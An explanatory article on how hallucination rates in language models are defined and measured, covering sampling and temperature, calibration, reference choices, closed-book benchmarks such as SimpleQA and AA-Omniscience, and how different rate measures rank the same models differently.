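# Hallucination rates in language models: how they are measured, and how sampling unlikely text produces unsupported statements

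## How a language model answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to produce their answers. The answers are fluent, and many are right, but some contain statements that are false or that nothing available to the model supports, such as a wrong birthday, an invented court case or a software package that does not exist. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where in 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers now apply it to summaries, answers from memory and the actions of software agents, and they no longer agree on what counts as a hallucination.

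In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Its answers to the same question varied because generating text involves a random draw. Judging them wrong required knowing the real birthday, which may never have appeared in its training data.

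### From probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The string DEEPSEEK, for example, may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new distribution. This repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the answer.

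In the birthday case, the model might give 5% to "03", 4% to "15", and the rest to many other days. Once the software has drawn "03", the model predicts a month to go with it, and the finished date has the same format as a correct one. The model cannot delete a token once it is drawn, though it can write a correction later. Many recent models write out long reasoning before the final answer, and the same loop generates that reasoning.

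The probability of a complete answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Whoever runs the model can reshape the next-token distribution before the draw. The usual control is temperature, written $T$. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

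At $T=1$ the model's own distribution stands. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At $T=0.5$ these become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at $T=2$ about 52%, 28% and 20%. The ranking never changes, only the gaps. At $T=0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding, and in the example it picks the 70% token on every run. (Truncation rules, a different kind of control, delete unlikely tokens before the draw.)

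Greedy decoding removes the randomness but doesn't guarantee the best answer. It can miss the full answer with the highest probability under the model. Suppose token A has a probability of 60% and token B 40%, but the best continuation after A has 50% and the best one after B has 90%. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with a probability of 30%, although the best answer starting with B has 36%. If the tokens of a wrong birthday are the most probable at every step, greedy decoding returns that birthday every time.

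Developers make these models in two stages. Pretraining on a large corpus gives a base model, which continues text. After "Who wrote *Emma*?" it may well produce another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, which replies "Jane Austen". Post-training also changes how reliable the model's probabilities are.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days that a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. They reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, made it less so.

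Researchers can measure an assistant's calibration from its answers alone. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used two methods. First, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. A calibrated model would be right on 75% of the questions where it stated 75%. Second, they put each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The models, all from 2024, consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. Answer frequency was more informative. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and the two roughly matched for OpenAI's o1-preview.

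A calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. For example, a model with no information about a set of birthdays might give each of the 365 dates an equal probability. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but if the model had to name a date, it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

### What the grader compares the answer with

A grader applies the label "hallucination" after the model has generated its answer, since the generation loop doesn't mark tokens as true or false. The grader may be a person but is often a program or another language model working from written instructions. It has to check the answer against a reference, and four kinds are in use: documents supplied with the question (including any that a search tool retrieved), the prompt itself, the training data, and established fact about the world.

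Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference it is checked against. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date is not in the reference text, so the addition is a hallucination by that standard, even though it may be true. Some benchmarks are designed to count such additions even when they are true. In *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,923 prompts, graders of summaries count every fact that the source text does not entail as a hallucination, whether or not it is correct.

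*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Meta, gives two Olympics examples in which whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. In the first, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Games on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In the second, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games after the Paris Games have ended. The answer is false, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because the training data support it.

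Two references can also conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia and mentions that the country lies on the east coast, above New York. The search tool returns a page describing Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. Before anyone can grade the reply, somebody has to decide whether to check it against the page or the user's premise.

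Researchers divide errors against an input into intrinsic errors, which contradict the input, and extrinsic errors, which add something the input does not support. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrates both with summaries. If the article puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome, the error is intrinsic. If the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest, the error is extrinsic. The rainforest claim is false, but the 1797 manuscript is extrinsic in the same way. Gumaan also notes that whether an addition is a fault depends on the task, since a translation should add nothing while a conversation often needs additions.

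An intrinsic error can occur even when the input is only a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The evidence was in the prompt, but the model received it as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1.

### Why graders rarely check the training data

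When a question comes with no document, the natural reference for checking the answer is the model's training data. Graders rarely consult it, because most developers do not publish it and it can run to trillions of tokens. A supporting sentence could be anywhere in the data, in any wording, alongside others that contradict it.

Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination by the training data, but they test for it using Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. They have a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, then grade each answer against the page. Answers that the grader cannot verify also count as hallucinations, because the questions have known answers. In practice, this tests factual correctness on a carefully chosen set of questions. Another of their tasks avoids relying on the assumption about Wikipedia by asking about things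 that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. No corpus should contain facts about it, so any confident description is unsupported. Ravichander and colleagues similarly ask about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, which could not have happened because Watt died before Nietzsche was born.

Ravichander and colleagues are also among the few who looked. They took statements that their graders had marked as hallucinations and searched for them in large, openly available training corpora. They sorted the results into three types:

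- Type A, where the correct fact was in the data and the model still got it wrong.
- Type B, where the data contained the false statement, or the model took a true one out of context.
- Type C, where the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

The mix of error types depended on the subject. When models named software packages that don't exist, the names often appeared verbatim in the corpora, which makes these errors Type B. When models named the wrong universities for US senators, the corpora often contained the right ones (Type A).

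Factual correctness is an imperfect stand-in for support. In type B, a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, so a factual grader records a hallucination even though the answer has support. The grader also marks a lucky guess correct, although nothing supports it. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a model with no information about someone's birthday that guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Such luck is rare for birthdays, but a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time. Copied falsehoods therefore raise the measured hallucination rate and lucky guesses lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

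Kalai and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that the training data contain no falsehoods, so every false statement is also unsupported. Their analysis still does not count lucky guesses, which are true but unsupported, as hallucinations.

Other researchers explicitly judge answers against facts about the world. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, draws 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The researchers argue that this is closer to what someone choosing a model for work needs to know than a measure of contradictions with the input or the training data. That seems fair as a measure of usefulness, but a wrong answer on the test doesn't show where the error came from.

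### Hedges, partial answers and abstentions

Many definitions also require the answer to be confident. OpenAI's post describes hallucination as a model "confidently" generating an untrue answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of this condition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Confidence in this sense depends only on wording, so a model that drew "03" at a probability of 5% and then wrote the date without comment has given a confident answer, however evenly the probability was spread across the options.

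Benchmarks differ in how they grade hedged answers, lists of candidate answers and partial answers. SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 short questions and three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect, because hedging does not excuse a contradiction. A right answer is still graded correct if it is hedged. Later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the same questions, rewrote the instruction on lists of candidate answers, and another benchmark, by Jackson and colleagues, added a grade for partial answers.

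| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong answer, with a hedge | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted, if the response states that it does not know |
| Several candidates, no choice among them | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted, if the response states that it does not know |
| Accurate but incomplete answer | Incorrect, or not attempted if the response admits the gap | Same as SimpleQA | Partial or incorrect, depending on the missing detail |
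| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Partial answers can be hard to distinguish from incorrect ones. Jackson and colleagues grade "25" as partial when the reference is 24.8, but their instructions mark a software version of "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is 1.5.0.

Other researchers write their own, shorter grading instructions, which differ in further ways. *Cortex* (2026) has its grader mark incomplete answers incorrect and count vague ones as abstentions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to ignore any verbal signs of doubt and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. If a model started adding "I'm not certain, but" to every answer, its SimpleQA score should stay the same. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, however, a wrong answer with that preface counts as an expression of uncertainty, so most of the model's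 hallucinations could disappear from the count even if its answers were no more accurate.

Kim and colleagues took factual questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had failed, and asked each one again with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings. If any version produced the right answer, they labelled the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they labelled it a confabulation. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they labelled it expressed uncertainty. The first two count as hallucinations and the third does not. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the failed questions were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, which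 removed about a third of the failures from the hallucination count.

The labels apply to questions rather than single responses. If a model first answers "I don't know" and then answers correctly when the question is reworded, the result is labeled a semantic illusion, a kind of hallucination. This fits poorly with a definition based on confident error.

### The dispute over definitions

Kim and colleagues also reviewed papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

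Definitions of hallucination differ on more than confidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the main categories changed. The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" were first used for tasks with a source text. As models took on open-ended questions, researchers began to distinguish factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the input) instead. *HalluLens* then revived the old labels with new meanings. In its usage, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, which includes lacking support there, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. The 1797 manuscript date is extrinsic in the older usage, but it would be intrinsic in the *HalluLens* usage if the prompt had included the reference text. Anyone comparing "extrinsic" rates from two papers has to check which definition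 each paper uses.

Bang and colleagues argue for leaving factual truth out of the definition. Judging truth requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or controversial, whereas the training data and the input are fixed. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies. Abstaining more often reduces hallucination without teaching the model anything, but a model with an outdated corpus needs new information. The distinction is sound, but outsiders can seldom inspect the training data it depends on, which is also a problem for Bang and colleagues' own benchmark.

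Liu and colleagues try to end the quarrel by making the reference a parameter. In their scheme a test designer specifies a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the state of a web page), what part of it the model can see, and a conflict policy $P$ that settles which source wins. The grader splits an output $y$ into separate claims $C(y)$ and decides whether each is true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

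$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $T$ is the rule that assigns the verdicts. In the paper's opening puzzle, the prompt includes a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Under this scheme, the reply is a hallucination if $W$ is the passage but not if $W$ is the real world.

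This works well as a list of things for a benchmark to declare, but it leaves a good deal open as a single definition. It counts false claims and excludes claims whose truth is unknown, whereas Ravichander and colleagues count everything the source does not entail. To match their count, a benchmark designer would have to stipulate that whatever the document omits is false. Hedges are also a problem, because Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as outside the scheme unless the model gives a checkable number such as 70%. They also mean to exclude errors of incentive, in which a model has the information that it is uncertain but has learned to sound sure anyway. The formula cannot exclude these errors, because a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell them from other false claims.

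Some researchers would make those incentive errors central and treat hallucination as mainly a failure of calibration and of willingness to abstain. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of a software agent whose picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it reports that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted. The example shows that abstaining does not repair missing knowledge, which few people dispute. But the agent's admission would not count as a hallucination under their own formula, and the example does not show that it should.

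### Unlikely tokens and rare facts

The word "tail" is also ambiguous in discussions of causes. It can mean the tail of the next-token distribution, the many tokens to which a model gives low probability at a given step. Random decoding matters because it can select these tokens. "Tail" can also refer to facts that the training data state only once or a few times. Bang and colleagues call these "long-tail knowledge", and Haas and colleagues use "tail" knowledge to mean niche questions. Kalai and colleagues, listing explanations from earlier research, name the two causes separately as "decoding randomness" and "long-tailed training samples". "Rare facts" is a clearer name for the second meaning.

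An error can involve a rare fact or an unlikely token without involving both. Every large corpus states the capital of France thousands of times, but the next-token distribution after "The capital of France is" still gives "Lyon" a small probability. Enough draws at temperature 1 will eventually produce "Lyon", while greedy decoding never will. For an obscure person's birthday, the model may spread its probability over the whole calendar, and the date it ranks first can be wrong. The true date may then be in the tail, where a rule that deletes unlikely tokens would remove it.

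## Hallucination rates on questions answered from memory

In a closed-book test, a model answers short questions from what it retained in training, without a document or a search tool. Each question has one checkable answer. For example, the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, include a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County. Answering "Polk County" is wrong, while answering "I don't know" counts as abstaining.

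The grader marks each response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Researchers compute several measures from the counts of each mark, and the measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Four measures from the same counts

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $p$ the number of partial ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. Together they make up all the questions asked, $N=c+i+p+a$. Then

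$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{wrong-answer share}=\frac{i}{N}$$

$$\text{conditional hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}\qquad\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, whether it knows the answer or guesses. The wrong-answer share measures how often someone who asks this kind of question will receive a false answer. The conditional hallucination rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often the model gives a wrong answer in the remaining cases rather than, for example, declining to answer. The net score counts correct answers and subtracts one point for each wrong one, on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis calls the conditional rate the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to mistake for the wrong-answer share.

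Any two of these measures are enough to calculate the others. If $A$ is accuracy and $h$ is the conditional rate, both written as fractions, then the wrong-answer share is $h(1-A)$ and the net score is $100\,[A-h(1-A)]$.

The conditional rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. It gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its conditional rate is 20%. If the model then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10, and its conditional rate is 10/20, or 50%. The rate rises because the denominator has shrunk while the number of wrong answers has stayed the same. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a conditional rate of 100%.

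### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and later closed-book tests borrowed much from it. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered the question independently. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers agreed. To make the test hard, they also required that at least one of four responses to each question from OpenAI's models be wrong.

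GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered 38% of the questions correctly, got 61% wrong and abstained on 1%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered 5% correctly, got 20% wrong and abstained on 75%. GPT-4o's conditional rate is therefore 98%, and Haiku's is 21%. Haiku also has the better net score, −14.5 against −22.6, although GPT-4o answered more than seven times as many questions correctly.

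Wei and colleagues reported accuracy, along with the percentage of attempted answers that were correct and an F-score that combines these two measures, instead of the conditional rate. They also suggested an average score with a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues based their net score on that suggestion, setting the penalty at one point.

SimpleQA's faults included wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and a lopsided choice of topics. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google corrected these in SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6, and in November of that year Google reported a score of 72% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The questions and answers in both sets are public, so newer models may have trained on them. As of late 2026, Artificial Analysis includes neither set in its methodology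 and uses AA-Omniscience as its closed-book test of factual recall.

### How AA-Omniscience is made and run

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience from academic and industry sources. It then filtered and revised them, and people reviewed the results. Each question had to have a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and state the required format.

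The agent rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound. It also removed questions about the source document rather than the subject, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

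Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. This separates the scores of strong models, but it also means that rates on AA-Omniscience come from questions chosen partly because models struggle with them. A user who asks for the capital of France is much less likely to get a wrong answer. The researchers warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for questions of a different difficulty.

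The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because they account for 44% of US wages and because people working in them already use language models. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in 2025, so outdated training data can explain few of the errors. All the questions are in English, and many sources come from English-speaking countries. Using GPT-5 to write the questions may favour models from the same family.

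Each model receives the topic, the question and an instruction to give only the answer. The prompt also includes an instruction to be clear when the model does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Kim and colleagues found that a single sentence like this can greatly change how often a model expresses doubt, so the same model could have a much higher hallucination rate without it.

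Decoding settings help determine whether sampling could have caused an error. Artificial Analysis runs models that do not reason before answering at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), so their wrong answers cannot come from randomly sampling an unlikely token. It runs reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another temperature. Sampling can still cause errors in reasoning models, but the default setting makes unlikely tokens rarer than they are in the model's own distribution. For example, at 0.6, three tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become about 86%, 11% and 3%.

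### The first results, November 2025

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a conditional rate of 48%. These rounded figures imply that it answered about 31% of questions incorrectly, giving a net score of about 5, consistent with the published score.

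GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Grok 4 had a conditional rate of 64%, so it answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly and had a net score close to zero. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a conditional rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% incorrectly and had a net score of about −10. Since their accuracy was the same, the whole difference in net score came from how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

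Claude 4.5 Haiku, another small model, had the lowest conditional rate, at 26%. But it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, for a net score of about −6. A reader who chose a model by its published hallucination rate would therefore have chosen one that gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

Larger models tended to have higher accuracy but not lower conditional rates. Among models with openly available weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2, because its conditional rate was only 51%. This pattern suggests that how many facts a model has stored is largely separate from how often it abstains when it lacks the answer, and that making a model bigger does not automatically make it abstain more. The best model varied by subject. Grok 4 came first in health and science, GPT-5.1 in business, and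 Claude 4.1 Opus in the other three subjects.

Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy of 53% was 14 points above the previous record, but it still gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not get right, the same conditional rate as Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 models. These rounded figures give a net score of 11.6, or up to 12.8 allowing for rounding, which is only just consistent with the published 13.

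The Decoder's article attributes an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% to GPT-5.1, but those figures belong to GPT-5. By the same arithmetic, a model with those figures would have a net score of −10, and GPT-5.1 was one of the few models that scored above zero.

### Version 1.1, October 2026

Within a year, the leading models had improved so much that some of the questions no longer distinguished between them. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, a revised set of 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company dropped the questions that models now answered too reliably, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. Version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader, whereas the original paper used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

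Net scores fell by 2 points on average between the versions, but the median change was 0.6 points, so a minority of models must have lost much more than the rest. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

If a model answered all the saturated questions correctly, removing them lowers its accuracy and raises its wrong-answer share, since the same errors are spread over fewer questions. Its conditional rate does not change, because that calculation excludes correct answers. The new and revised questions can change all of the measures.

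Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes a smaller set for others to use. Its live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports that the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 when the new version came out, and that the public score was 0.2 points lower on average. Researchers can therefore use the public questions to estimate a model's overall score.

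The close match is little evidence of whether models have trained on the test, because the company calibrated the public set to agree with the private one, and the comparison dates from the public set's release, before developers could train on it. If some models later score much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would be evidence that they trained on the public set.

### Reading the current scores

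Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, run at its maximum reasoning setting, leads the live page with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores, 53% and 13, on an easier set of questions. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of Fable's answers are wrong. The remaining 9% are partial answers and abstentions. Fable therefore gave wrong answers to about 12 of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, a conditional rate of about 57%. Since both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

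When Fable fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time and abstains or answers partially the rest of the time. Across all of these difficult questions, it gives a wrong answer to about 12 in 100.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest conditional rate on Artificial Analysis' page, 4% at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11% at the high setting. At that setting, the model failed to answer 42% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 11% of those, or about 4.6% of all questions. Subtracting 4.6 from 58 gives a net score of 53.4, and rounding can explain the difference from the published 54.

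The 58% accuracy and the 4% rate should not be combined, because the first comes from the high setting and the second from the medium one. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a lower rate that matches the medium setting and says the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, at most 55% of its responses were not correct. The 4.2% is a share of those responses, so wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of the total. Voss describes the 4.2% as the share of all factual questions on which the model hallucinates, an easy mistake given the name "hallucination rate".

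The table compares these models with two others and a hypothetical model that always abstains. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the published ones.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Conditional rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12%* | 9%* | 57%* | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 17%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
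| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48%* | 2%* | 50%* | 4% | 46 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Fable looks about five times as prone to hallucination as Carbon at the high setting when measured by conditional rate, and about two and a half times as prone when measured by wrong-answer share. Fable also has a higher conditional rate than Opus 5.5 despite giving fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and the rate is calculated over only the remaining questions.

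Each model's conditional rate is also calculated on a different set of questions. Fable's covers the 21% of questions that it did not answer correctly, which are probably among the hardest in the set. Carbon's covers twice as many, which must include many that Fable got right. A difference between the two rates therefore reflects both the models' behaviour and the questions each one missed.

The likelihood that a given answer is wrong is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct and wrong answers combined, leaving out abstentions and partial answers. It is about 13% for Fable, 7% for Carbon at the high setting and 4% for Argon. Carbon's answers are more reliable than Fable's by this measure, but Fable gives 21 more correct answers per 100 questions. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether the user can find the missing facts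 elsewhere.

The choice of measure also affects overall rankings. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, a score of general ability out of 100. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low conditional rate, so a model that always abstained would get 5. The index does not use the net score. Fable and Carbon at the high setting each get about 10 points from AA-Omniscience, although their net scores are 13 points apart.

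### Low rates from models that know little

A model that declines every question gets a perfect conditional rate and a perfect wrong-answer share, as the last row of the table shows. Only accuracy reveals that the model is useless. Its net score of zero places it below any model that is right more often than it is wrong, but Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would still have ranked fourth of the 36 models in November 2025. They regarded this as a minor weakness because no model behaved that way. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

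The current leaderboard shows a mild form of the problem. The third-lowest conditional rate on Artificial Analysis' page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The largest models have hundreds or thousands of times as many. A model this small can store few of the specialist facts that the questions ask for, so its low rate suggests that it abstains on most of them. Its wrong-answer share is also at most 8%, because that share divides the same number of wrong answers by all responses rather than only those that were not correct. It does better than Fable on both measures of error.

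This behaviour has some value. A small model that reliably admits ignorance can pass the question to a search tool, and Jackson and colleagues recommend models with low accuracy and low conditional rates for that kind of work. But a low rate says nothing about how much the model knows, and a reader needs its accuracy as well. (Whether wrong answers should cost more than abstentions, and how much more, is a separate question about incentives.)

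Partial answers also lower the conditional rate, because they count in the denominator but never as hallucinations. A model can therefore improve its rate by answering imprecisely, just as it can by abstaining. Published totals usually combine partial answers with abstentions, so they don't show how much of a low rate comes from vagueness.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's models show the largest change. Gemini 3 Pro had a conditional rate of 88% on the first version of the test in November 2025. On version 1.1, the rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at the high setting. The wrong-answer share fell from about 41% to between 2% and 5%.

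The change of question set can hardly explain a fall this large. Removing saturated questions barely affects a strong model's conditional rate, and the average net score across models moved by only 2 points. The improvement also appeared before the questions changed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September while the first version was still in use, attributed the model's gains partly to lower hallucination. The new questions and the new grader still make the exact size of the fall uncertain.

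Most of the change is in what the models do when they lack an answer. Of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 correctly and 41 wrongly, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 6. Argon answered 48 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 50. Argon's lower accuracy does not establish that it knows less, because the newer questions are harder. The results show that a developer can remove most of the wrong answers on a closed-book test without a matching increase in correct ones.

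Carbon answers more questions than Argon. Out of every 100, it gets 10 more right and about 2.5 more wrong. Its conditional rate is nearly three times as high, at 11% compared with 4%, but its net score, which counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one, is also higher, at 54 compared with 46. A report that gave only the hallucination rate would therefore make Carbon look worse than Argon, even though it does better on the net score.

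## Hallucination rates in document-based and long answers

An answer to a short factual question can be graded as a whole, but a summary, a biography or a reply to a medical question can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Some researchers report the share of claims that fail a check, and others report the share of responses with at least one failed claim. The second figure can be many times the first for the same set of answers.

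### Checking an answer against a supplied document

When the prompt includes a document, the grader can check the whole answer against it. In the most detailed version, the grader splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported or unsupported by the document.

Suppose that, according to a short passage, a museum opened in 1998 and had 40,000 visitors in its first year. A model summarises the passage as "The museum opened in 1998, drew 40,000 visitors in its first year and charged no admission." The passage supports the first two of these three claims but doesn't mention admission. The hallucination rate is therefore one in three per claim and 100% per response.

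The third claim fails even if the museum really was free. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract or a patient's record wants to know what is in it, and a detail the model added from memory looks just like one from the document. Conversely, if the passage gives the wrong opening year, a summary that repeats the mistake passes. The hallucination rate from a document test therefore measures how often the model makes claims the document doesn't support, not how often it makes false ones.

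FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, applies this standard to long documents. Each of its 1,719 examples has a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Three language models from different companies grade each response, and the benchmark averages their verdicts, because a model may favour answers from its own family. The graders first reject any response that doesn't properly address the request, so a model can't score well with one safe but useless sentence. They then check every claim that needs support against the document, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. At launch the best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%, so about one response in six failed.

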